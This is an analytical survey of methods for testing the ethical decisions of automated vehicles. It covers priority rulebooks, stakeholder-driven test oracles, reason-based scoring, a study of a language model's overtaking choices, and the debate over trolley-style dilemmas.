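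A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority relation called a preorder. Under a preorder, one rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or the rulebook can leave their order open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y, written x ≲ y, if

∀ r: r(x) > r(y) → ∃ r′ > r: r′(x) < r′(y)

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and r′ > r means r′ outranks r. In words, whenever x does worse than y on some rule, it must do better on a more important one. If the rules form a single strict ranking, the tester compares the scores on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if those scores are equal.

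### Passing a stopped lorry

Suppose a lorry has stopped partly in the lane, and its driver is standing in the road beside it. The centre line is solid and nothing is coming the other way. The car can wait a minute for the lorry to leave, cross the line and pass one metre from the lorry driver, or stay in its lane and pass 40 centimetres from the lorry driver.

One rule requires the car to leave pedestrians a metre of room and scores any shortfall. The others score how far the car goes over the solid line and how long it stands still.

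| | Room rule: shortfall (m) | Line rule: distance over (m) | Delay rule: time stopped (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

If the rules are ranked room, line, delay, squeezing past comes last because it is the only option that violates the top rule. Waiting and crossing the line tie on room, but waiting ranks higher because it doesn't violate the line rule. If delay outranks the line, crossing ranks above waiting.

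Now suppose the rulebook puts room first but leaves the line and delay rules unranked against each other. Waiting does worse than crossing on delay, and crossing does worse than waiting on the line. Neither option does better on a rule that outranks the one it does worse on, so neither is at least as good as the other, and the oracle returns no verdict between them. It still ranks squeezing past below both.

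Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because they leave manufacturers free to decide details that don't matter to whoever writes the rulebook. Filling a gap can change what a car does. In an experiment with nuTonomy's planner, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed too close when lane keeping ranked higher.

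### From a ranking to a pass or fail

A test needs a pass mark as well as a ranking of trajectories. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, fail a trajectory if they can find a controller that violates the ranked rules less in the same situation. The controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes them according to their priority and keeps the violations as small as possible. It must also stay within the vehicle's acceleration and steering limits, so a car doesn't fail for not making a manoeuvre that was physically impossible.

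If leaving enough room ranks first, not crossing the line second and avoiding delay third, a car that crosses the line to pass the lorry fails the test because it could have waited. Xiao and colleagues require any two rules to be either ranked or equal, so they would have to decide how the line and delay rules compare before testing. A more lenient tester could leave that undecided, pass both a car that waits and one that crosses the line, and fail only a car that squeezes past the lorry.

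When a car fails under this method, the manufacturer can inspect the better trajectory that the search found. A pass is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed a better trajectory. The search can also wrongly fail a car if it uses hindsight. For example, it may fail a car for slowing down in case a pedestrian stepped out, because the recording shows that the pedestrian stayed on the kerb.

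Xiao and colleagues score each violation at each moment, then combine the scores over time and over all the people or objects involved. They allow several ways of doing this, including taking the maximum and adding. With the maximum, a car that passes ten pedestrians too closely scores no worse than a car that passes one just as closely. A tester who cares about how many people the car endangers should add the scores.

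The SPRUCE criterion of uniformity does not fit this method, because a rulebook scores one outcome at a time and uniformity is a relation between outcomes. A car that leaves women 1.1 metres and men 1.6 metres never violates a one-metre rule. To detect the difference, a tester has to compare matched runs, as Tang and colleagues' equal-treatment relation does.

### How well do rulebooks match human judgement?

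*ScenicRules* is the most complete test built on rulebooks so far. Chang and colleagues wrote 19 rules on matters such as collisions, keeping to the correct side of the road and passenger comfort, and sorted them into seven groups. They then compared the rulebook with Reasonable Crowd, a public data set of 92 scenarios in which people chose between pairs of trajectories.

The rulebook matched the human preference for 80.9% of pairs. Statistical models trained on the same kind of data scored between 78.4% and 82.3%, so the rulebook did about as well without any training. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to variation between people, since the median annotator agreed with the combined preference only about 84% of the time. A better rulebook could still score above 84%, because the data set has a single combined preference for each pair, even where annotators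 disagree.

Choosing the best ranking for each scenario separately raised agreement to about 86%. Some of that gain would occur even if context made no difference, because each ranking is fitted to the same answers used to measure agreement. But one case suggests that context does matter. When pedestrians walked up close to the car, the standard rulebook favoured swerving to give them more room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians themselves had closed the distance.

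Small changes to the formulas also affected the results. The standard rule requires the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. Checking only its centre point changed 69 preferences and lowered agreement by about two percentage points. Changing how the rulebook classifies vehicles as ahead or to the side altered only 23 preferences, but it changed the decisive rule in 251 cases. This matters if a regulator wants explanations for the oracle's verdicts, because two versions that usually agree on the verdict may still differ on the reason for it.

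Chang and colleagues then ran two driving agents in a simulator. One was a simple planner that followed a set path, and the other had learned by trial and error. Each drove in 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports, with 30 variations of each. Depending on the set of scenarios, between 77% and 99% of runs violated at least one rule. A run counts towards these figures even if its only violation is minor or unavoidable.

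Chang and colleagues compared the agents by giving each run an error value from 0 to 1, with more weight on higher-ranked rules. In the common scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists, the simple planner did better, averaging 0.124 against the trained agent's 0.161. In near-accidents involving such people, the trained agent did better, at 0.105 against 0.265. The scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists showed the same reversal. A tester who used only near-accidents would therefore have preferred the agent that drove worse in the common scenarios. These averages come from a search for violations, so they do not estimate how either agent would do on a typical trip.

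Engineers also use ranked rules to control cars and predict their movements. *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (2023) turns a ranking into a single reward for predicting trajectories. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) is about a controller designed to follow a rulebook. According to *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), earlier research showed that ranked catalogues of rules can substantially reduce violations in simulation.

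### Tiny breaches of important rules

Under a strict ranking, a car should never violate a higher rule to avoid violating a lower one. If the line rule outranks delay, a car should wait behind the lorry for an hour rather than cross the line by a centimetre. The error value in *ScenicRules* is even less flexible, because it ignores the size of a violation. Each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it. In the lorry example, the weights are 4 for room, 2 for the line and 1 for delay. Leaving the pedestrian 99 centimetres of room scores 4, the same as leaving 40.

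One reply is to set thresholds so that very small violations don't count. This helps, but a tester has to apply them carefully. Suppose three ways of passing the lorry driver leave 0, 4 and 8 centimetres less room than required, and take 30, 20 and 10 seconds respectively. If the tester ignores any difference in room of less than 5 centimetres, the second beats the first on time and the third beats the second on time, but the first beats the third on room. Every option loses to another, so a car would fail whatever it did. The tester can avoid this by treating every shortfall below 5 centimetres as zero. The first two options then tie on room, the second wins on time, and the third comes last.

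Censi and colleagues suggest learning some thresholds from data, including the minimum clearance from an obstacle, so that cars adapt to local driving culture. This seems harmless for comfort, but it could make a bad habit the standard for clearance from people. If a car learned from drivers who pass cyclists at 60 centimetres, it would treat that distance as enough.

Another reply is to give some rules equal rank and combine them into one score. Suppose the combined rule gives one penalty point for every ten seconds stopped and five for every metre over the line. Waiting a minute behind the lorry scores 6 and crossing scores 3, so the car should cross. If the lorry were leaving in 20 seconds, waiting would score only 2, and the car should wait. Many sensible drivers would do the same. This brings back the problem of choosing weights, which also affects Geisslinger's planner, but here the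 weights only trade time against crossing a painted line. The room rule still ranks above both, so no saving of time can justify squeezing past the pedestrian.

Grouping the rules also makes the ranking easier to review. Nineteen rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways if some pairs can stay unranked, while seven strictly ranked groups have 5,040 possible orders. A regulator can adjust the order for a particular context. Chang and colleagues suggest, for example, that an ambulance on duty might put progress above keeping to the correct side of the road, and that a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance.

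### Justifying the order

A rulebook applies a ranking consistently, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right. Chang and colleagues' standard order puts compliance with the road layout, including staying on the correct side, above the group that appears to contain clearance from pedestrians. In the lorry case, squeezing past therefore seems to rank above crossing the line. They present the order only as a baseline that users can change. Its overall agreement with human preferences was 80.9%, but that score may reveal little about a particular moral choice.

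*DriveCombo* (2026) uses another complete ranking to write multiple-choice questions about conflicting traffic rules. Pedestrians' lives come first, followed by emergency vehicles, people directing traffic, traffic lights, signs and road markings. Defensive driving comes near the bottom. Under a strict reading of this ranking, a driver would be wrong to edge over a line as a precaution before anyone's life was in danger.

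An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how much the order of the rules can matter. They made their planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and limited the car's braking so that it could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more time to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. Under the second rulebook, the car avoids blame but hits at a higher speed. It also avoids hitting a driver who had done nothing wrong, so there is a moral case for this ranking as well as a commercial one.

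The formulas can contain moral choices that nobody intended. Censi and colleagues propose scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that the car slows down as much as possible. But at the same speed, a heavier person receives more energy. If a car hits someone at 36 km/h and carries them along, an 80 kg adult gains about 3.6 kilojoules and a 20 kg child gains less than 1. A car that had to hit one of them would score better by hitting the child. Chang and colleagues' formula, which adds the energy the car loses, has the same effect.

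As with Geisslinger's weights, people can at least inspect these choices and correct them. Censi and colleagues say only the safety of people is settled as the top priority, and the order of the other groups is open for discussion. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* similarly argues that deciding how these vehicles should drive requires political consensus as well as moral argument.

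Regional rulebooks would let countries reach different conclusions without starting again. A shared rulebook could rank the rule on room for pedestrians first and leave the line and delay rules unranked against each other. One country could then require cars to wait behind the lorry, and another could let them cross the line. Both would still forbid squeezing past. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse a strict preference: ranking two unranked rules, combining rules of equal rank, and adding a rule below all the others.

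This guarantee favours the rules that regulators write first. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200 rules, compared with about 15 in nuTonomy's software at the time, so regulators would be adding rules for years. A country that later wanted a rule about leaving room for cyclists could place it at the bottom, below passenger comfort. If it placed the rule any higher, it would have to recheck how the rulebook ranks manoeuvres.

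## Testing against the standards and reasons of the people affected

A rulebook ranks everyone's interests in a single order, which somebody has to choose. Some researchers would rather leave that choice open by letting people who share the road with automated vehicles each state their own standard, then testing where a vehicle departs from it. A cyclists' group, an ambulance service and a taxi operator could each get a different report on the same car.

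Akintunde and colleagues at King's College London proposed a general design for such tests in 2023. They don't commit to a moral theory. The tester needs only a record of what the vehicle perceived and did, not access to its software.

### The testing loop

The process starts with an ethical model, a formal statement of which actions or outcomes a stakeholder considers better or worse. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in how the vehicle behaves. The model can come from laws and guidelines, or from examples the stakeholder has judged. The framework uses the model to generate scenarios, runs them on the driving system and records what the vehicle does. A component called the conformance analyser compares each recording with the model and checks whether the behaviour passes.

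The stakeholder reviews a selection of passes and failures and marks any verdict they disagree with. Each marked verdict becomes a counter-example, and a learning component adjusts the model to fit it. The cycle repeats until there are no more counter-examples.

Suppose a cyclists' group starts with the rule that cars must leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking. In one recording, the analyser fails a car for leaving 1.3 metres as it creeps past a cyclist in a traffic jam, but the group thinks the car did nothing wrong. In another, the analyser passes a car that overtakes at 90 km/h and leaves exactly 1.5 metres, which the group finds frightening. The revised model might require more room at higher speeds. After a few rounds, the group agrees with every verdict it sees, and the loop ends.

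The loop ends when the stakeholder accepts the verdicts, even if the car is still failing half its tests. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise that cyclists had approved the test, even though its car had failed it.

Agreement also depends on which recordings the stakeholder sees. If they all show daytime driving, the group won't discover that its model gives bad verdicts on night driving. Akintunde and colleagues therefore want the recordings to represent the vehicle's overall behaviour.

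### Three kinds of oracle

The framework has a template for each of three traditions in moral philosophy. In the formulas below, α is the sequence of things the vehicle perceives, Obj gives the value of what the vehicle does, and ε is the margin of error the tester allows.

Duty-based ethics judges actions by rules. The template gives each action a value and compares the vehicle's last action, a, with the ideal one:

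Obj(ideal after α) − Obj(a after α) ≤ ε

The values can be as simple as "forbidden", "neutral" and "obligatory", each one step apart. With a margin of zero, a vehicle fails if it does something neutral when it was obliged to do something else.

Consequence-based ethics judges actions by their effects. This template takes the whole sequence of actions, β, and values it by what happens in the environment, env:

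Obj(ideal after α, env) − Obj(β after α, env) ≤ ε

Here the value is a weighted sum of the effects on everyone involved, including the patient in an ambulance.

The values in the ambulance example were −1 for blocking it, −0.5 for damaging a car and −2 for hitting a person. A vehicle that blocks the ambulance to spare a parked car therefore falls short of the ideal by 0.5, and fails if the margin is 0.1.

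The choice of template can reverse the verdict. Suppose giving way would damage several parked cars. A duty-based model that treats "damaging cars" as one kind of action still scores it −0.5, while a consequence-based model that uses the same numbers adds up the damage:

| Cars damaged by giving way | Score by rule | Summed score | Verdict on blocking, by rule | Verdict on blocking, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
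| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Fail | Fail |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Fail | Pass |

With three cars, the summed model also fails a vehicle that does give way, because blocking would have scored half a point better.

Most people would think that letting an ambulance through matters more than avoiding three dented doors. A stakeholder could mark the verdict as a counter-example, and the learning component could lower the value of blocking an ambulance. But that value would have to fall below −2 to make blocking worse than damaging four cars, and blocking would then count as worse than hitting a person. The stakeholder would have to change the value of hitting a person too. Akintunde and colleagues accept that a single scale is often too simple and that values may need several dimensions.

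The team's numbers are provisional. In the talk *Testing Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, team member Mousavi (2023) used −1 for both killing someone and damaging a car, which taken literally makes them equally bad. The consequence-based version in the same talk used −100 for a death. Mousavi listed the values, the ideal action and the margin as open problems. One suggestion was to rank only some pairs of actions, much as a rulebook can leave two rules unranked.

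The last template comes from virtue ethics, which judges an agent by comparison with an exemplary one. Akintunde and colleagues call the exemplar a "robotic saint". It consists of a set S of situations paired with the saint's responses, and B is the corresponding set for the vehicle. The vehicle passes if

∀b ∈ B ∃s ∈ S: dist(b, s) ≤ ε, and ∀s ∈ S ∃b ∈ B: dist(b, s) ≤ ε

where dist measures how much two behaviours differ. (The formula in the paper repeats the first condition, but the accompanying text describes both.) The second condition catches a vehicle that copies only part of the saint's behaviour. If the saint sometimes waits behind cyclists and sometimes overtakes them, a car that always waits could meet the first condition but not the second. Another version checks whether the vehicle's behaviour gets closer to the saint's over longer stretches of driving.

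A tester could build the saint from records of human driving, with accidents as examples of what to avoid. The result would probably be a safe driver but not necessarily a considerate one. Many drivers crowd cyclists without ever hitting one, and this method would not count their behaviour as something to avoid.

### People as the oracle

Other researchers have asked people to judge instead of using formulas. Akintunde and colleagues recount that Allen, Varner and Zinser described a "Moral Turing Test" in 2000, in which an observer compares a machine's behaviour with people's without knowing which is which. A system passes Anderson and Anderson's Ethical Turing Test if it acts as an expert in ethics would.

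Matching ordinary people is a low standard. A car that shared human drivers' racial bias in yielding to pedestrians might be impossible to tell from a human driver. Matching experts could avoid that, but whoever picks the experts has a large influence on the result.

Human judgement is also slow and expensive, so some researchers try to learn a person's standard from a small number of answers. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows an evaluator the outcomes of two scenarios and asks which is better. One statistical model predicts the measurable outcomes of a scenario, and another predicts how much the evaluator will like them. The system then picks new scenarios that would most improve its models or that they predict will match the evaluator's priorities. In a simulated power grid, it produced different tests for a stakeholder who cared about serving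 neglected areas and one who cared about cost.

This is close to a working version of the King's College loop, but no stakeholders took part. Instead, the language model GPT-4o made the comparisons from written descriptions of what each stakeholder wanted. The main trials involved power grids and a firefighting drone, and a further trial involved traffic routes. None involved a car's manoeuvres.

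The method also assumes that evaluators are honest, that their standards don't change, and that someone has listed every relevant measurement in advance. The last assumption would be a problem on the road because if, for example, the list includes the gap between a car and a cyclist but not how long the car followed behind, the system can't learn that being followed is unpleasant. Fixed standards are also hard to reconcile with Akintunde and colleagues' hope that people will understand their own concerns better by using the test.

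### Scoring a manoeuvre by three people's reasons

A group at Delft University of Technology starts from "meaningful human control", a principle that first emerged in debates about autonomous weapons. One of its requirements, the tracking condition, is that an automated system's behaviour should respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turn this into a score for each trajectory T that a car could take:

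S(T) = B(w) × [w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + w₃F₃(T)]

F₁, F₂ and F₃ measure how well the trajectory suits a policymaker, the car's occupant and a cyclist. The weights w say how much each person counts, and B is a penalty for uneven weights. Each F is an average over the manoeuvre of a score between 0 and 1:

- The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane. The score is 1 while it does, and e^(−0.2x) when it is x metres over the centre line.
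- The occupant wants to arrive on time. The score is 1 until the car has spent longer close behind the cyclist than the occupant will tolerate, and then falls to e^(−0.2t) after t more seconds.
- The cyclist wants safety and comfort. The score falls when the car comes closer than a set distance, and falls further if it stays close for too long.

The simulation is based on a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The cyclist rides at 5 km/h and nothing is coming the other way. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

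Oddly, the score favours the closest pass even though it is meant to include the cyclist's reasons. The formulas suggest why. A companion paper sets the cyclist's comfortable distance at 8 metres. With that setting, the part of the cyclist's score that depends on distance is about 0.23 when the car passes at 60 centimetres and 0.28 when it passes at 1.6 metres. If the extra metre takes the car over the centre line, the policymaker's score drops from 1 to 0.82. Although the cyclist is the one who could be killed, moving over lowers the policymaker's score by more than three times as much as it raises the cyclist's.

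Which option comes out best depends on the weights. More weight on the cyclist favours the large gap, and more weight on the policymaker favours staying behind. Suryana and colleagues present this as a way to make the choice of weights visible, and say that their method does not prescribe the right ones.

The penalty B is meant to stop a tester from ignoring anyone. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is 0. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the paper reports a penalty of 0.487, but its printed formula gives about 0.40. More seriously, B multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number, so it can't change their ranking. If the occupant had 98% of the weight and the other two people 1% each, all the scores would be very low, but the occupant's preferred manoeuvre would probably still score highest.

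The companion paper, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), uses similar functions to monitor a car as it drives. If anyone's score falls below 0.7, the car looks for a new plan. In simulation without the monitor, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With the monitor, the occupant's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The monitor can detect that a plan no longer suits somebody, but it has no method for deciding whose reasons should take priority.

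The researchers took the tolerances from published studies of cyclists and drivers, and did not ask any policymaker, passenger or cyclist to judge the trajectories. They accept that real people may judge them differently. A police officer, for example, might consider any crossing of a solid line illegal, however small.

### Do stated reasons change a model's decisions?

*CARE Drive*, from the same group in February 2026, tests vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. Such a model can give good reasons for a decision it would have made without them. The framework therefore prompts the model for a decision with and without a list of human reasons, and checks whether the decision changes.

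The scenario is again the cyclist and the double line. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from academia and six from industry. The reference answer comes from these interviews, which produced 13 kinds of reason, such as safety, legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness.

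In the first stage, the researchers looked for a model and a style of prompt that reliably gave the experts' answer, which they took to be overtaking. They ran each combination 30 times. GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions never overtook when the prompt left out the reasons. Adding the reasons led GPT-4.1 to overtake in 20 runs. When the prompt also told it to reason step by step, or to compare the two options in turn, it overtook in all 30. The smallest version overtook in at most 11 runs with any prompt.

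The researchers then tried GPT-4.1 in other situations and chose the prompt that compares options. In the second stage they showed it an oncoming vehicle and varied five things: the time to collision with that vehicle, whether another car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had followed the cyclist, and whether the explanation had to be short. That makes 120 combinations, each run 30 times. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of overtaking:

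| Change from the baseline | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to collision instead of 1.7 | 74.3% |
| A car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

These are estimates from the fitted curve. The model almost never actually overtook with 1.7 seconds to collision, so the baseline figure is too high.

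The model's response to the oncoming vehicle is sensible, but its responses to the other factors are harder to defend. Time spent behind the cyclist made no significant difference, although the cyclist's discomfort and the occupant's impatience were supposed to be reasons to overtake. A hurried passenger made the model more cautious. A car waiting behind made it less cautious, as it does many human drivers, but it isn't obviously right to give in to pressure from behind when someone is coming the other way.

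The largest effect came from the length of the explanation, which is morally irrelevant. In one of the first-stage checks, with 8.5 seconds to collision, GPT-4.1 overtook in 93% of runs when its answers could be any length and in none when they had to be short. The long answers took nearly 20 seconds on average, by which time the oncoming vehicle would probably have gone past. A test in the CARLA simulator used short answers, and the car matched the cyclist's speed while it waited for a decision. The car overtook when the road was empty and stayed behind the cyclist when a vehicle was coming.

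The expert reference is also weaker than *CARE Drive* suggests. The paper reports that a clear majority of experts recommended overtaking, but the interviewers had asked what the road users would do next, and many experts answered with a prediction. Suryana and colleagues identify six who said that the car should overtake and one, a specialist in law, who said that it should follow. The six are a majority of those who said what the car should do, but only a third of those interviewed. The interviewers later asked the experts which manoeuvre they preferred, but left those answers for future work.

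The experts had also seen a video in which the opposite lane was empty. When the researchers chose between prompts, they counted overtaking as agreement with the experts even when a vehicle was approaching. Real drivers often accept gaps shorter than 8.5 seconds, so the manoeuvre may have been safe, but nobody had asked the experts about it.

Only the prompt changed, so the added text almost certainly caused the jump from 0 to 30 overtakes. It is less clear that the model was weighing the reasons. The text included an instruction to put avoiding physical harm first and to weigh everything else, including legality, against the other considerations. That instruction alone could have been enough to permit crossing the line. The researchers always supplied all 13 reasons together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A useful control would be a prompt of the same length that gave legality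 priority over convenience, which should keep the car behind the cyclist.

*CARE Drive* concedes much of this. Its discussion section disclaims any causal link between reasons and decisions, although its abstract refers to one, and says that the results may depend on how the prompt expresses the reasons. The paper presents the framework as a way to diagnose a model's behaviour, and recommends testing it in other situations, such as merging and giving way to pedestrians. The framework succeeded in that more modest role, because it showed that a model could respond to the right considerations with one prompt and ignore them with another, but this doesn't establish that the model drives well with either prompt.

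### Lasting disagreement

Stakeholders may go on disagreeing after they have seen all the evidence. In the Delft interviews, the researchers gave the experts three ways to deal with the cyclist and said which people's wishes each one met:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Road policymaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | Not met | Met | Met |
| Overtake within the lane | Met | Not met | Met |
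| Overtake using the opposite lane | Met | Met | Not met |

Each manoeuvre satisfies two people and disappoints the third, so counting votes gives a three-way tie. But the passenger risks being late for a meeting, while the cyclist risks being hit. To prefer one manoeuvre, a tester has to compare those losses, and so make the moral judgement that this approach was meant to leave to others.

Akintunde and colleagues reply that they don't aim to resolve such disagreements. They offer people specific scenarios to discuss, the ones on which the stakeholders' separate models conflict. When no complete model is possible, they suggest using weaker properties, such as metamorphic relations. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) try to let people negotiate conflicts before engineers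 build the system. They write human values as formal requirements and check them automatically for conflicts. Their example is a network of medical sensors worn on the body.

Separate verdicts for each stakeholder are useful to a manufacturer or a campaign group that wants to know where it stands, but a regulator has to approve or refuse the car. The verdicts can still narrow the regulator's decision, because a manoeuvre that fails under every stakeholder's model is easy to reject. For the rest, the regulator needs a further rule, for example that no gain in convenience can outweigh a serious danger to someone else.

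### Who gets asked

The people a tester consults may not be the people at risk. The Delft interviews included experts on ethics, law and human behaviour, but the researchers did not recruit anyone as a cyclist, and most of the participants worked in the Netherlands, the United States or the United Kingdom. Experts may know more about cyclists' injuries than most cyclists do, but they may also be more willing to accept cyclists feeling uneasy in exchange for smoother traffic.

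*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) tests definitions of "stakeholder" on imagined cases, including the owner of a for-profit prison, and argues that a purely financial interest should not be enough to qualify. It borrows a criterion from earlier work on business ethics, under which a person is a stakeholder if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to them. By that standard, a pedestrian who has never used a robotaxi is a stakeholder, but an investor who merely wants faster trips is not.

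Akintunde and colleagues treat representation as one of the main challenges. They want participants with different backgrounds and relations to the vehicle, and test cases that people without technical training can understand. They also think groups with little power over how companies design these systems could use their framework to record their concerns and show where a vehicle goes against them.

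The framework alone would not make that possible. A group of wheelchair users would also need a simulator, someone to run it and a copy of the driving system to test. The manufacturer decides which groups get a copy unless a regulator can require it to give access.

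## Whether unavoidable collisions make good tests, and how moral scenarios are generated

Researchers disagree about whether tests should include scenarios in which a collision is unavoidable. Many of these scenarios are versions of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person.

De Freitas and colleagues argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that dilemmas about unavoidable collisions are too contrived to be useful in practice and should not inform engineering or policy. Anthony and De Freitas (2019), in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, add that there is no evidence that human drivers ever face an instant choice between two fatal outcomes with no alternative. They also doubt that a car could detect the personal details that many dilemmas depend on, such as someone's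 profession. But they accept that engineers may teach cars to prioritize avoiding pedestrians over avoiding parked cars, which is a more ordinary ethical choice.

In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* (2015), Bryant Walker Smith wrote that people had been asking "who to kill" more than any other question. He thought such dilemmas were relevant but overhyped, and that the more important question was how safe automated vehicles should be before companies sell them. A car that drives carefully will usually avoid these dilemmas or be able to stop quickly when they arise.

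David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, goes further. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that he calls the trolley problem a myth, because in theory an automated car could never face an accident it could not prevent. This is too strong, because a pedestrian can step out from behind a parked van 2 metres in front of a car. To be certain of stopping, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared would have to pass every parked van at 20 km/h or less, even if it reacted instantly. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes a similar point about other drivers, who could swerve at any moment. A car that treated each of them as a threat would have to take evasive action many times a day.

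### How often does a car have a choice?

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argues that automated vehicles will almost certainly crash sometimes, even when every sensor and algorithm works perfectly. Most unavoidable collisions involve no choice between victims. A choice requires at least two manoeuvres that the car can still carry out, each of which would hurt different people. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) calls such situations extremely rare even among human drivers, who would have to notice the collision in time.

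No published study of crash records seems to have counted unavoidable collisions that leave the vehicle a choice. The nearest evidence comes from Alam and Zhang, who used a language model to analyse 970 reports of collisions involving automated vehicles in California from October 2014 to March 2026. The largest group, 27.4%, was rear-end crashes involving a stopped automated vehicle. Being hit from behind while stopped usually leaves the vehicle no decision to make. Conflicts at junctions made up 18.6% and lane changes or merges 16.1%.

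These categories do not show whether the car could have hit someone else instead. To find out, a researcher would need to know who was in the next lane and how much room the car had. The reports described these details much less well than the general type of crash. Even if a careful reader found no such choices among the 970 collisions, the true share of collisions with one could be as high as about 0.3%.

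The case for testing dilemmas often relies on the size of future fleets. Suppose a real choice between victims arises once in every billion kilometres, a rate invented here for illustration. The 56.7 million miles in Waymo's safety research would have had about a 9% chance of including one. A fleet of a million cars, each driving 15,000 km a year, would face about 15 such choices annually. The absence of known cases so far is therefore weak evidence that none will occur later.

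Walker Smith points out that existing automatic emergency braking and steering systems act just before a crash, so they could face the kind of dilemma that people imagine for driverless cars.

### Speed and control

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reports an objection by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A car travelling slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a fast car probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt.

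A rough calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a car's tyres can provide at most 8 metres per second squared of acceleration, shared between braking and steering. Suppose also that the car reacts instantly and must move 3.5 metres sideways to reach the next lane.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to reach the next lane | Range in which the car can swerve but not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
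| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 11.9 m | Almost none |
| 70 km/h | 23.6 m | 17.5 m | About 6 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 25.5 m | About 23 m |

At 50 km/h or less, a car with enough room to change lanes almost always has enough room to stop. At 100 km/h, there is a 23-metre range of distances at which it can change lanes but not stop. The car covers that range in about 0.8 seconds, which is very short for a person but long enough for a computer that updates its plan several times a second. Real steering takes time to build up, so the true ranges are smaller. But a car that needs to move only 1.5 metres sideways to miss someone could be able to steer around them but not stop at speeds as low as about 32 km/h.

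Himmelreich's objection therefore applies well to full lane changes in town but less well to fast rural roads. The calculation may also explain why Tang and colleagues sent their car towards a zebra crossing at 100 km/h. At an ordinary town speed, the car either could have stopped or could not have reached the other lane. Critics could fairly call such a scenario contrived, since few roads with zebra crossings carry traffic at that speed.

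### Is braking always the answer?

Some critics argue that a car faces no real dilemma even when it has two options. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) claims that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because of how tyres grip and how little the car can find out in time.

Steering reduces the grip a car has left for braking. If someone is 28 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, braking in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared reduces the impact speed to about 65 km/h. To reach the next lane in the same distance, the car must accelerate sideways at roughly 5.3 metres per second squared. That leaves about 6 for braking, because the squares of the two accelerations can add up to no more than the square of 8. The car would then hit a person in that lane at about 75 km/h.

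Hölzer (2025) works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but wrote this article in *Enter Technico* as a doctoral student in Hamburg. Hölzer also wants braking to be the default, because swerving brings the car towards other road users, including some it may not have detected, and their reactions are hard to predict. Leaving the road adds the risks of poor grip and rolling over. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot reliably detect age or gender, and cannot always count the people in front of them.

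This conflicts with Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair's hope that programming will, for the first time, make it possible to determine the consequences of unavoidable accidents in advance. Engineers can fix a rule in advance, but if the car cannot count the people ahead, the rule may not have the intended result.

If Davnall and Hölzer are right, dilemmas become easier to use as tests because the oracle is simple. A car fails if it steers away from one person and towards another, whoever they are. It also fails under Koopman and Widen's rule against steering towards someone who was not already in danger.

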